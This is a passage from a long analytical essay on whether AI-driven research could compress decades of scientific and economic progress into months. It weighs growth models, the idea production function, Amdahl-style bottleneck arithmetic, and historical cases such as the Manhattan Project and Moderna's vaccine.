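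Roodman, who wrote his study for the funder Open Philanthropy, gives an example of how such a loop accelerates. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, it reinvests enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4 units a year. Over the next generation, the same rate of reinvestment adds four units to each input, which triples them, and output rises ninefold to 36. In the generation after that, output rises 49-fold. If technology stayed fixed, output would only double each generation.

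Human workers are one of these inputs, but extra output has not increased their number in this way since the demographic transition. AI could replace them, but only if it can do all of their work, including running the factories and power stations that make and power the chips. Investors also have to keep buying chips, which they will do only while the extra research pays for them.

This loop runs through the whole economy, so it is slower than one in which better algorithms let existing chips run more AI researchers. Natural resources may also limit it. When Roodman added resources that production uses up, his simulated economy grew explosively and then collapsed.

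### A median date of 2047

Roodman also tried to fit a hyperbolic curve to estimates of gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year) from 10,000 BC to 2019. In his equation, the growth rate can rise with the level of output, and random shocks push output up or down, as the Black Death or the world wars did. He estimated the exponent e at about 0.55, so each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before.

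Starting from the 2019 level of output, his equation reaches infinity at a median date of 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either side. The range covers only the uncertainty in estimating that median. It does not include the spread of dates that future shocks could cause, or the possibility that the equation is wrong.

There are signs that it is. Roodman repeatedly fitted the equation to the data before a given date and compared its predictions with what happened next. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predictions, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. All four data points since 1990 were low. If the equation were right, high and low results would be mixed at random instead of coming in runs. Without the shocks, a curve with his exponent and date would have world output growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019. By his figures, output doubled between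 2000 and 2019, or grew about 3.7% a year.

Roodman thinks another economic explosion will happen if the long-run pattern continues, most plausibly through AI. He doesn't expect infinite output in 2047 or at any other date, because people take time to adopt innovations. The 2047 date depends on a curve shaped largely by births, land and harvests, which have little bearing on when AI will be able to do research. Even if the curve held exactly, output would not double in less than a year until about 2044.

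### One curve or several jumps

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), the economist Robin Hanson explains the same history as a series of periods of steady exponential growth, each much faster than the last, rather than as a hyperbola. One version of his model adds several exponentials together, and the other lets each mode of growth change into the next, either suddenly or slowly. The table gives the doubling times.

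| Mode of growth | Doubling time, first version | Doubling time, second version |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed, dominant from about 1730 | 58 years | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

Hanson prefers the second version, in which each new mode grows more than a hundred times faster than the one before. Another jump of similar size would make the economy double about every two weeks. With the first version, the same method gives doubling times from under three weeks to four years.

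Both versions fit the data with an average error of under 2%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, but they have more adjustable parameters. The prediction of a two-week doubling time relies on only three past jumps, one of them from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human hunting societies. Hanson's 6.3-year doubling time for industry implies growth of more than 11% a year, which the world economy has never sustained. He attributes the gap to a slow transition to industry that is still under way.

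Ben Garfinkel doubts that the ancient data can support any such curve. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he traces Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Growth clearly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he finds almost no evidence that this continued an older hyperbolic trend. A one-off transition fits the evidence at least as well. He fitted a growth equation to population figures up to 1700 and got a plausible range for e of −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, the value for exponential growth.

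A calculation from the debate that followed shows how much the evidence for accelerating growth depends on poor data. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, noted that the usual estimates have the population growing about fivefold between the year 0 and 1700. At that rate, it would have grown 13,000-fold in the preceding 10,000 years. Kremer's figures show growth of only about fortyfold in that time, so growth must have accelerated. But if the early estimate is too low and the population only doubled between the year 0 and 1500, the same reasoning gives a hundredfold increase over the earlier period, and little of the evidence for acceleration remains.

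Christiano accepted this point but still preferred to explain growth as continuous acceleration with random variation, because growth accelerated after 1500, the only period with fairly reliable figures, and a single accelerating process needs fewer assumptions than several separate modes. Garfinkel replied that foraging, farming and industrial societies differ in so many ways, from their sources of energy to organised research, that separate modes are just as believable. In modern times, countries of similar size have also grown at very different rates, often because bad institutions held some of them back, which a theory based on population alone cannot explain.

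Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether the growth rate rises in direct proportion to size (e = 1), although any positive e eventually leads to infinity. He was open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes, but pointed out that Hanson's separate growth modes also lead to extreme growth if new ones keep arriving.

Garfinkel's criticism seriously weakens the claim that history was already on course for an explosion this century. It weakens the argument that AI could restore the loop much less, because that argument relies on a mechanism, not on population estimates for 5000 BC. Judging whether the mechanism would work requires modern evidence about AI and returns to research.

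### Generations, not months

The Industrial Revolution is the best-documented large acceleration in economic history, and it was slow. According to Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth*, world output took 200 years to double in the period ending in 1765, 100 years in the period ending in 1860, 40 years in the period ending in 1900 and 15 years in the period ending in 1975. Growth became about 13 times faster over those two centuries. Since 1975, doubling has taken 20 years or more. In Kremer's figures, growth in income per head accelerated at a similar pace, rising from 0.5% to 2% a year over the whole nineteenth century.

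World output is an imperfect measure of scientific progress because an invention can take decades to spread. The same delay would apply to much of what AI systems discovered.

Proponents can reply that accelerations should take less time as the economy grows faster. Hanson argued in a 2016 interview published by Fox Business that each past transition took less than one doubling time of the old economy. With output now doubling in about 20 years, a similar transition could take up to two decades. In *Testing My Growth Model*, he predicts that at some point in the next century or so, the economy will change within five years to one that doubles every month or faster. Even in this prediction, the economy reaches that pace only after a transition that takes years.

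Christiano gives an example of how AI could accelerate economic growth. Suppose an automated part of the economy doubles every one to two years. By the time it makes up a tenth of the economy, it adds about five percentage points to yearly growth, and one or two years later it adds ten. That would be faster than any past change in the world economy, but Christiano thought growth at these rates was unlikely to produce a fast takeoff. An acceleration within months would need a feedback loop that does not have to wait for new factories. Better algorithms running on existing chips might provide one.

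## Chips and crops: more researchers for the same rate of progress

Even without a feedback loop, a sudden supply of AI researchers could speed up science. How long the speed-up would last depends on how fast further progress gets harder. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with technological progress in chips, crops, medicine and the US economy as a whole. In almost every case, research effort rose many times over while technology improved no faster than before.

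### Eighteen times the researchers

Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by dividing spending on research by the wage of a skilled worker. The result, which they call the effective number of researchers, is the number of people the money could hire if it paid for nothing else. Clancy gives an example in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review for the OECD. An industry spends $20 million on research in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000 a year, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000. It has 1,000 effective researchers in both years, even if half the money goes to equipment and materials.

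Research productivity is the growth rate of technology divided by the number of researchers. For chips, the growth rate hardly changed. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a pattern engineers call Moore's law. This is a continuous growth rate of 35% a year. But by the end of the period, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity therefore fell 18-fold, halving about every ten years.

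Bloom and colleagues estimate β by dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth of technology. They assume λ is 1, so r is 1/β.

| Technology | Increase in research effort | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip, 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | 5-fold or 23-fold | 4.5 or 7.2 | 0.22 or 0.14 |
| Productivity of the US economy, since the 1930s | 23-fold | 3.1 | 0.32 |

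With a β of 0.2, doubling the number of transistors makes the next percentage gain about 15% harder. With a β of 3.1, doubling the economy's productivity makes the next gain almost nine times as hard. MacAskill and Moorhouse's values for technology as a whole give nearly the same r as the last row.

Corn has two sets of figures because it is unclear which research to count. Research on better seeds grew 23-fold, but research on seeds and crop protection together grew only about fivefold. Soybeans and wheat show the same pattern, but cotton's research productivity rose slightly on the broader count.

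Clancy's rounder numbers for corn imply a much lower β. US agricultural research stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, while corn yields rose steadily by 1.5 bushels per acre a year, from about 100 bushels to 150. The annual growth rate therefore fell from 1.5% to 1%. If research staff is constant and the growth rate falls by a third when yields rise by half, β is 1. Clancy warns that the real calculation is less simple, but the gap between 1 and 7.2 shows how much β depends on whose work one counts.

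For medicine, Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by the number of scientific articles or clinical trials, and progress by years of life saved. Research productivity fell by a factor of 1.2 to 25 across heart disease and various cancers. Years of life saved are not a percentage growth rate, so these results don't provide a β comparable to the others.

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still relied on these findings for traditional industries. AI software may differ because of its feedback loop.

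### A thousandfold jump

Research productivity fell 18-fold over 43 years, while the number of researchers grew slowly enough that rising difficulty could cancel out the growth. If the number rose a thousandfold overnight, rising difficulty would take a long time to cancel out the increase, so the 18-fold fall does not refute the forecast.

The idea production function gives the size of the effect. Suppose technology has been improving at a steady rate g, because growth in staff has just offset rising difficulty. Research effort then jumps by a factor of J and stays there. If A₀ is the level of technology at the jump, then

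growth rate of A = g·J^λ·(A/A₀)^(−β)

d/dt (A/A₀)^β = β·g·J^λ

The second line follows from the first by the chain rule, and its right-hand side is constant. So (A/A₀)^β rises in a straight line from 1. T years of progress at the old rate multiply A by e^(gT), which means that (A/A₀)^β has to reach e^(βgT). The time this takes is

(e^(βgT) − 1) / (β·g·J^λ)

For thirty years of Moore's law, g is 0.35 and T is 30. If λ is 1, then β is 0.2 and the starting staff would need about 102 years to do the work alone. A thousand times as many researchers would need a thousandth of that, or 37 days. If λ is 0.5, β has to be 0.1 to keep r at 5, and the larger staff would need about 20 months.

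The table adds two other values of λ and repeats the calculation for the whole economy, using MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure of 4% annual growth in research effort.

| λ | Thirty years of progress in chips | Thirty years of progress in the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 days | 21 days |
| 0.75 | 5 months | 3 months |
| 0.5 | 20 months | 16 months |
| 0.2 | 9 years | 8.5 years |

The economy takes less time than chips in every row, even though its β is far higher. Thirty years of Moore's law multiply the number of transistors by about 36,000, while thirty years of general technological progress at 1.25% a year bring an improvement of about 45%. β appears in the formula only multiplied by g, and in a field with steady growth this product equals λ times the growth rate of research effort. A forecast that measures progress in years therefore depends on how fast the field had been adding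 researchers, and much more on λ.

The burst ends once the field has made as much progress as it would have made while its staff grew a thousandfold at the old rate. For chips, with staff growing 7% a year, that is about 99 years' worth of progress. The field makes this progress in 14 years if λ is 1, most of it near the beginning, and in about 28 years if λ is 0.5.

These numbers describe a rerun of the past, such as the progress of 1971 to 2001 with a thousand times the researchers of 1971. They don't predict the next thirty years of chips, because the equation has no term for the physical limit on transistor size. The densest chips now have roughly 200 million transistors per square millimetre, and at 36,000 times that density each transistor would have about the area of one silicon atom.

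The 37-day estimate also treats labour as the only input. A single batch of advanced chips takes around three months to make, so one experiment would take longer than the 37 days. And because the effective number of researchers includes money spent on equipment, a thousandfold increase in it means a thousand times as many laboratories and test chips as well as people.

AI would at first multiply researchers but not their equipment. Suppose researchers and equipment each account for half of research spending and can partly replace each other, so that doubling the researchers alone raises research effort by 41%. A thousandfold increase in researchers then raises effort only 32-fold. Thirty years of progress in chips takes a little over three years if λ is 1, and more than nine if λ is 0.5. If researchers and equipment can't replace each other at all, the extra researchers add nothing until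 more equipment arrives.

### How much do extra researchers help?

The 37-day and 20-month answers fit the history of chips equally well. When research effort and technology each grow at a steady rate, the data determine only the ratio of λ to β, so a λ of 1 with a β of 0.2 predicts the same record as a λ of 0.5 with a β of 0.1. Estimating λ and β separately requires data from periods when research effort suddenly sped up or slowed down.

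Even then, the estimates are poor. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) analyze data on US productivity, computer chess and other software. They propose that any measure of research effort should at least explain the data better than a model in which effort makes no difference (λ = 0). They write that measures of effort often fail this test in practice.

The measures of research effort are too poor to show its effect on progress. For example, if an economist uses patents to measure research effort, a change in patent law can change the number of filings without changing the amount of research. Technology does not respond to the change in filings, so the estimate of λ comes out too low.

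Erdil and colleagues also cite two reviews by the economists Neves and Sequeira that pool many separate estimates. The 2018 review found that a larger stock of existing ideas makes new ones only slightly harder to find. The 2020 review found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort, which economists call the stepping-on-toes effect. If both are right, this crowding explains more of the growing research effort that progress requires than rising difficulty does. That would weaken the case for the forecast, because suddenly adding researchers can outpace rising difficulty but makes crowding worse.

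A simple model shows how duplication could have this effect. Suppose a field has 1,000 equally promising problems, and each researcher picks one at random. A hundred researchers cover about 95 of the problems. A thousand cover about 632, because many choose the same ones, and 10,000 cover practically all of them. The first tenfold increase in researchers multiplies the number of problems under study by 6.6 (a λ of about 0.8), and the second multiplies it by only 1.6 (a λ of about 0.2). As with Trammell's logarithmic equation, λ falls as the workforce grows, so a value estimated from a period of modest growth would be too high for a thousandfold jump.

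AI researchers under one owner could avoid some of this waste. The owner could assign each problem to one copy, so that 1,000 copies would cover all 1,000 problems. The next 9,000 copies would still have to double up or find new problems. The number of worthwhile problems in a field at any one time may therefore matter more than how well the copies coordinate, and no estimate of λ measures that number.

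Members of large teams must also spend time keeping up with one another's work. A team of ten has 45 pairs of colleagues, while a team of 1,000 has almost half a million. Human science has moved towards teams, and the evidence on how well this works is mixed. According to Clancy, the number of papers per author barely changed through the twentieth century and has since risen slightly. Judged by papers alone, more scientists have meant proportionally more output. But Clancy also cites work by Chu and Evans, who found that the most-cited papers in a field change more slowly as the field grows. This could be because newcomers add less in a crowded field, or because large fields tend to be old ones, where the best ideas are already familiar.

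No past episode comes close to testing a thousandfold jump in research effort. Bloom and colleagues found increases of at most a few tens of times, spread over forty years or more. A new field can grow a thousandfold from a handful of founders, but this also takes years, and its recruits bring knowledge from older fields. Counting only the people inside the field would credit them with ideas that came from outside.

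Computer chess illustrates this problem. Erdil and colleagues tracked the decline in computing power that Stockfish, an open-source chess program, needed to play at the same level. Its efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers added a neural network. The technique came from a programmer who worked on shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, so a count of people working on chess programs would leave that programmer out.

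### Which definition of progress?

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues object in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that the result for chips depends on how one defines an idea. If each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage, research productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, productivity rose about 64,000-fold, because chips were gaining transistors more than a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971.

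Guzey and colleagues also point out that the definition of research productivity changes between cases. Bloom and colleagues count added years of life for medicine but percentage growth for crops, even though crop yields rose roughly in a straight line. Guzey and colleagues calculate that, with a logarithmic definition, medical research productivity would have risen by a factor of 1.2 between 1975 and 2006.

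This is a fair criticism of the word "ideas", and Bloom and his co-authors concede much of it in their paper. They call their definition convenient and suggest that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title. They chose percentages because, in standard models of economic growth, income grows at a constant percentage rate only if technology does too. Clancy finds that, despite the argument over words, researchers largely agree the data show that constant percentage growth has required more and more research effort.

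The choice of definition makes little difference to the forecast, which is 37 days under either one when λ is 1. The 18-fold fall and the 64,000-fold rise both follow from the same idea production function with a β of about 0.2. As chips improve, each researcher adds a smaller percentage but a much larger number of transistors, as happens whenever β lies between 0 and 1.

The choice of fields is a more serious problem. Progress in a single technology may slow while new technologies keep appearing, as cars did when there was little left to gain from breeding faster horses. Guzey and colleagues note that a study of computing a century ago would have looked at gears or relays and missed the transistor. The data also somewhat favor fields where research effort and output are easy to measure. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, but it depended on generators, fluorescent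 bulbs, LEDs and much else, and they did not know how to count all the relevant research. Easily measured fields are probably more mature than average, so they may show more of a decline.

They respond by looking at broader measures, which should capture new technologies as well as old ones. For the whole US economy, they use total factor productivity, the output that a given amount of labour and capital produces. They estimate that the economy must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate. They found a similar decline in research productivity when they compared companies' research with their sales, employment and market value. Boeing and Hünermund, whose work Clancy also reviews, found the same for companies in China and Germany.

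However, total factor productivity depends on more than technology. It can fall because consumers spend more on services or because fewer workers move to where the jobs are, two of the reasons the economist Dietrich Vollrath gives for the US slowdown since 2000. Sales have a similar weakness, since a company can sell more of the same product by entering a larger market. The broad evidence makes it less likely that new fields fully offset the decline in old ones, but the value of β for technology as a whole remains very uncertain.

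### Nature or institutions?

Part of the decline in research productivity may come from how people organise research. The blog Nintil found that the chip results depend heavily on Intel. Calculations that include the company show a much steeper fall, possibly because Intel got worse at research while ideas stayed as easy to find. Bloom and colleagues' baseline is near the middle of the range of estimates.

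Clancy lists broader explanations of this kind: companies have withdrawn from basic science, scientists have grown older on average, and universities increasingly judge them by citations. He leaves open how much of the decline each explains. None fits every case. Pressure to collect citations could slow academic biology, but it is harder to see why it would raise the cost of better seeds or reduce the return on research at Chinese companies.

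If institutions explain much of the decline, β is lower than the estimates suggest. AI researchers do not age or compete for academic posts, so a company that used them could avoid some of these problems and sustain the burst for longer. A shortage of people to guide the copies could still offset part of this advantage, which would show up as a lower λ.

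## Wartime research and Covid-19 vaccines: how far calendar time can shrink

Hiring more researchers does not always make experiments go faster. American research in the Second World War and the development of Covid-19 vaccines are good tests of how much calendar time a crash programme can save, because both had about as much money and priority as they could use.

### Wartime research

In June 1940, a group of scientists led by the engineer Vannevar Bush persuaded President Roosevelt to fund research on new weapons. A new agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), ran the programme from 1941. In *America, Jump-Started* (2023), Gross and Sampat count more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities, worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. About 6,000 leading scientists took part. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in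 eight US patents, more than five times the prewar share.

OSRD's best-known successes built on earlier discoveries. Short-wave radar depended on the cavity magnetron, which British physicists had invented and brought to America in September 1940. By spring 1941, a new laboratory at MIT was testing a radar set in an aircraft. Alexander Fleming had discovered penicillin in 1928, and a team at Oxford had shown in 1940 that it cured infected mice. American companies then learned to grow the mould in large tanks, and by mid-1944 they were making enough penicillin to treat the wounded in Normandy.

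More people did not always help. During the war, about a thousand British and American chemists tried to make penicillin synthetically so that it would not have to be grown from mould, but they failed. John Sheehan succeeded at MIT in 1957, after nine years of work with a small group.

The Manhattan Project grew out of the same programme. Bush's organisation paid for early uranium research at Columbia, Chicago and Berkeley before the army took over. Gross and Sampat point out in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* that people who want to copy the wartime effort usually cite the atomic bomb, although fission was only one of its dozens of programmes.

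German chemists discovered fission in December 1938, and the first bomb exploded in July 1945, six and a half years later. The army's project took just under three of those years. It employed about 130,000 people at its peak and cost $1.9 billion by the end of 1945, roughly $30 billion in 2022 prices. More than 80% of the money went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced uranium-235 and plutonium, and about 4% went to Los Alamos, where the scientists designed the bombs.

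The scientists finished designing the uranium bomb in February 1945 but had to wait until late July for enough enriched uranium, so designing it faster would not have made it ready any sooner. For the plutonium bomb, Los Alamos had planned a simple design, but in spring 1944 the first samples from a reactor turned out to contain too much of an unstable form of plutonium for that design, and the laboratory had to switch to a much harder one. Some physicists had suspected this might happen, but nobody could measure it until a reactor had made the samples.

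The project's leaders saved time mainly by doing things in parallel. They built three kinds of uranium enrichment plant, as well as plutonium reactors, before they knew which would work. No one knows how many years this saved, because no peacetime government had tried to build an atomic bomb, and without the war perhaps none would have paid for the plants.

The wartime programme had effects long after it ended. Gross and Sampat compare clusters, each made up of one technology in one county. By 1970, the clusters that had relied most on OSRD funding were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year than clusters that had received none. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the centre of radar research, electronics patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell back, and then climbed to ten times their pre-war level by 1960.

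Most of this later growth came from companies and inventors who had not done the war work. New firms started up or moved in, and inventors learned from one another. Gross and Sampat call this feedback loop self-sustaining, but it took decades because people had to move and start companies.

### From genome to vaccine in 342 days

Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on the design of their vaccine two days later.

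| Event | Date in 2020 | Days since the genome |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists settle the design | 13 January | 2 |
| Moderna finishes the first batch for trials | 7 February | 27 |
| First volunteer receives a dose | 16 March | 65 |
| Final-stage trial begins | 27 July | 198 |
| First result of that trial | 16 November | 310 |
| US regulator authorises the vaccine | 18 December | 342 |

Design took 0.6% of the time. If it had taken no time at all, the vaccine would have been ready on day 340.

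The final trial had 30,000 participants and took 112 days to produce a result, largely because it had to wait for people to fall ill. Participants received two doses four weeks apart, and the trial counted only illnesses that began at least two weeks after the second, so no illness could count until six weeks after a participant's first dose. The first analysis was based on 95 cases, 90 of them among people who had received a placebo. If the virus had been less widespread, reaching that number would have taken longer. The regulator also wanted about two months of safety data after the second dose.

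The previous record was about four years, for the mumps vaccine of the 1960s, and many vaccines have taken ten years or more. Moderna was therefore about four times as fast as the record and perhaps ten times as fast as usual. Much of the gain came from overlapping steps that companies normally take one after another. By August 2020, the US government had committed about $2.5 billion to Moderna's vaccine, so the company could begin large-scale production before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked.

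The comparison with mumps overstates how much faster the 2020 programme was, because the two-day design depended on years of earlier research. In 2005, researchers found how to alter RNA so that it provoked less inflammation. Others had developed fatty particles to carry it into cells. Work on MERS, a related virus, had shown how to hold the spike protein in the shape that antibodies need to recognise.

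After authorisation, Covid-19 vaccines also had to reach people. At the end of 2021, more than a year after the first ones were ready, about four in ten people worldwide had not received a dose.

A crash programme can get laboratories, trial sites and regulators' attention ahead of other projects, an advantage that science as a whole cannot have. *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) includes disruption to other research among the main tradeoffs in a crisis. Bush's scientists had to leave other projects, and millions of AI researchers would not. But they would still compete for hospitals and volunteers, so every disease could not receive the priority that Covid-19 had at the same time.

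### The arithmetic of waiting

A simple formula gives the most that a faster researcher can save. Suppose a project takes one unit of time, and AI speeds up a share f of it by a factor of S. The remaining share, 1 − f, takes as long as before, while the accelerated part shrinks to f/S. Therefore

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/S)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much extra processors can speed up a program. The table applies it to research.

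| Share of the original time that stays slow | Rest runs 10 times faster | Rest runs 100 times faster | Rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 1.7% | 8.7 times | 38 times | 60 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

Compressing thirty years into six months requires a 60-fold speed-up. Even if AI did everything else instantly, steps that cannot be sped up could take no more than one sixtieth (1.7%) of the original time. If the other steps ran 100 times faster, the limit would be 0.7%, or about 74 days out of thirty years, which is less than one trial like Moderna's would take.

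A tenfold speed-up, Amodei's estimate for biology, is much easier to achieve. It would compress a century of medical progress into ten years. If everything else were instant, all ten years could be spent waiting, which is long enough for several successive rounds of trials.

Only the longest chain of dependent steps counts towards 1 − f, the slow share. A trial that runs alongside other work adds no time unless that work needs its result. A field's slow share can therefore change, and the best replies to the formula are about ways to reduce it.

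### Weak links

The same reasoning applies to inputs other than time. Charles Jones, the economist behind the idea production function, calls bottleneck tasks "weak links". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he notes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. A person still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer can invert it almost instantly.

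Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turn this into a model. It depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and an infinite amount of some tasks still produces a finite output. If AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of all costs, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

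(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. At that value, unlimited free software would raise US output by less than 1%, because software accounts for about 2% of output. They also consider AI that performs, with infinite productivity, half of all paid work, which is equal to a third of output. That would raise output by less than a fifth.

These results are very sensitive to σ. The last column of the table shows the same formula applied to research, as the largest share of costs that could remain unautomated if research output rose sixtyfold.

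| σ | Gain from automating a third of costs | Gain from automating 95% | Share that can remain for a sixtyfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 times | 3.6 times | 0.007% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 20 times | 1.7% |
| 0.7 | 2.6 times | about 1,100 times | 17% |

At σ = 0.5, weak links limit output as much as slow steps do in the formula for waiting, and at lower values they limit it more. At σ = 0.7, research output could still rise sixtyfold if AI left a sixth of research untouched. Nobody has measured σ for the tasks that make up scientific research, so this argument alone isn't enough to accept or reject the forecast.

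The calculation also assumes that the people AI replaces do no other work. If they moved into the remaining tasks, output would rise further. Jones and Tonetti's full model lets workers and machines move between tasks, and it includes a feedback loop in which automation leads to new ideas, which lead to more automation. In this model, if AI continues the historical pattern, income per person in 2060 is only 13% above the present trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, but only if machines can eventually do every essential task.

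These forecasts rest on a weak measurement. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to identify which tasks had been automated in each period, a step they call "heroic". They estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. Their paper is a draft, and they warn the numbers may change.

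Critics mostly object to the timing. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because its author expects automation to come earlier than Jones is willing to consider. In Jones and Tonetti's own model, growth explodes once the last weak links are automated, so both sides could accept the mechanism and still disagree by decades about when that will happen.

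### Ways around the slow steps

Proponents of the forecast have several answers, and some have more evidence behind them than others.

By choosing better experiments, AI could reduce the number that scientists need to run. If slow experiments take up 10% of thirty years of research, or three years, AI would have to eliminate five sixths of them to finish in six months. In February 2025, Google presented an AI "co-scientist" that took two days to suggest how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Microbiologists at Imperial College London had reached the same answer after about a decade of work but had not yet published it. However, the system had access to one of their earlier papers, which contained an important clue, and their experiments were still needed to show that the suggestion was right.

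Simulation can replace some experiments. After the United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, its laboratories used computer models to check ageing weapons. They could rely on well-understood physics and on data from more than a thousand earlier explosions. Biologists rarely have theory that reliable or data that extensive. Even so, regulators have begun to accept substitutes for some tests. In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration announced a plan to replace animal tests for some drugs with computer models and lab-grown human tissue, though the drugs would still have to go through trials in people.

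Researchers can also test treatments in parallel. In March 2020, British doctors began a large trial that tested several Covid-19 treatments at once against a shared comparison group. By June, they knew that dexamethasone, a steroid, reduced deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third.

When each experiment depends on the result of the last, working in parallel means running many experiments that turn out to be unnecessary. Suppose a project needs ten experiments in a row, each with two possible results that call for different next steps. To do all the work at once, the project would have to run every experiment that might be needed, which is 1,023 instead of ten. With ten possible results each, it would have to run more than a billion. AI could reduce these numbers by predicting which results are likely, but only to the extent that its predictions are good.

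Some delays are also a matter of choice. In 2020, researchers could have deliberately infected vaccinated volunteers and had a result within weeks, at some risk to the volunteers. A society that wanted faster results could permit more trials like this, but they would not speed up the testing of treatments for slow diseases, where a patient's condition may take years to change.

Robots could do the laboratory work. In early 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had directed an automated laboratory through experiments on producing proteins outside living cells. The system tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of production by 40%. It tested the mixtures in each round side by side but ran only six rounds, because planning the next round required the results of the last. Automation greatly increased the number of experiments per round, and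 it can also shorten each round, but not below the time the chemistry takes.

AI-designed drugs still need years of clinical trials, even when the early steps get faster. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target for a drug against lung scarring and to design the molecule, rentosertib. It had a candidate ready for pre-clinical testing after about 18 months, a stage that often takes several years. The first trials in people began around the end of 2021, and in June 2025 Insilico and its collaborators published results from 71 patients. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The results are encouraging, but the trial was too small to establish that the drug works.

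Longer follow-up can also fail to confirm a promising early result. In May 2025, the company Recursion dropped a drug it had found with the help of AI, for a disease of blood vessels in the brain. Scans after a year had hinted at a benefit, but later data did not bear it out. A better model might have predicted the failure, but researchers would need many patients' outcomes over several years to train one.

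Pure mathematics and much of software need few experiments, so their slow share may be close to zero. Decades of progress in months are most plausible in these fields. The formula gives no reason to expect the same in medicine, where current evidence points to faster design and more experiments at once, but with trials still taking months or years.

### Slow adoption

A discovery may also take a long time to matter outside the laboratory. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world over decades. Their category of "normal" technologies includes ones as important as electricity and the internet.

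*Lab vs. Life* summarises their argument, which divides progress into four steps. Researchers invent methods, such as a new way to train models. Companies turn the methods into products. People and firms start to use the products. Then organisations, laws and habits change to make good use of the products. Each step has its own speed limit, and the later steps depend on people. For example, factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors, which took about forty years.

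Narayanan and Kapoor also point to the gap between trying AI and relying on it. In 2024, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. AI has improved a great deal since those figures were collected.

The part of their argument most relevant to forecasting science is that slow adoption can slow invention. Developers of self-driving cars had to put cars on real roads to discover rare situations, improve the software and then drive in more places. They could not have done this much faster without accepting more accidents. Faster thinking will not remove this delay where AI has to learn from use in the same way, but if AI can learn from simulations or proofs, slow adoption limits only the benefits of research and not its pace.

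In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that their view would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that the effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that this does not make AI continuous with earlier technologies. The reply is persuasive because AI, unlike electric motors, which could not redesign the factory, might help reorganise the firms that adopt it, or run new firms that have no old habits to change. Changing laws and building public trust would still take time.

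### Broad automation instead of a burst of research

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu expect AI to bring enormous growth, but not through a burst of research. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they too have a commercial interest in their forecast. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *AGI is still 30 years away*, Besiroglu compares talk of an intelligence explosion to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, finance, law and cities, and none would have been enough alone.

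Erdil gives the light bulb as an example. The idea was simple, but Edison had to try many filaments, and then build power stations and lay cables before anyone could use the bulb at home. Likewise, nobody could have designed today's solar panels twenty years ago, because manufacturers learned how to improve them by making them.
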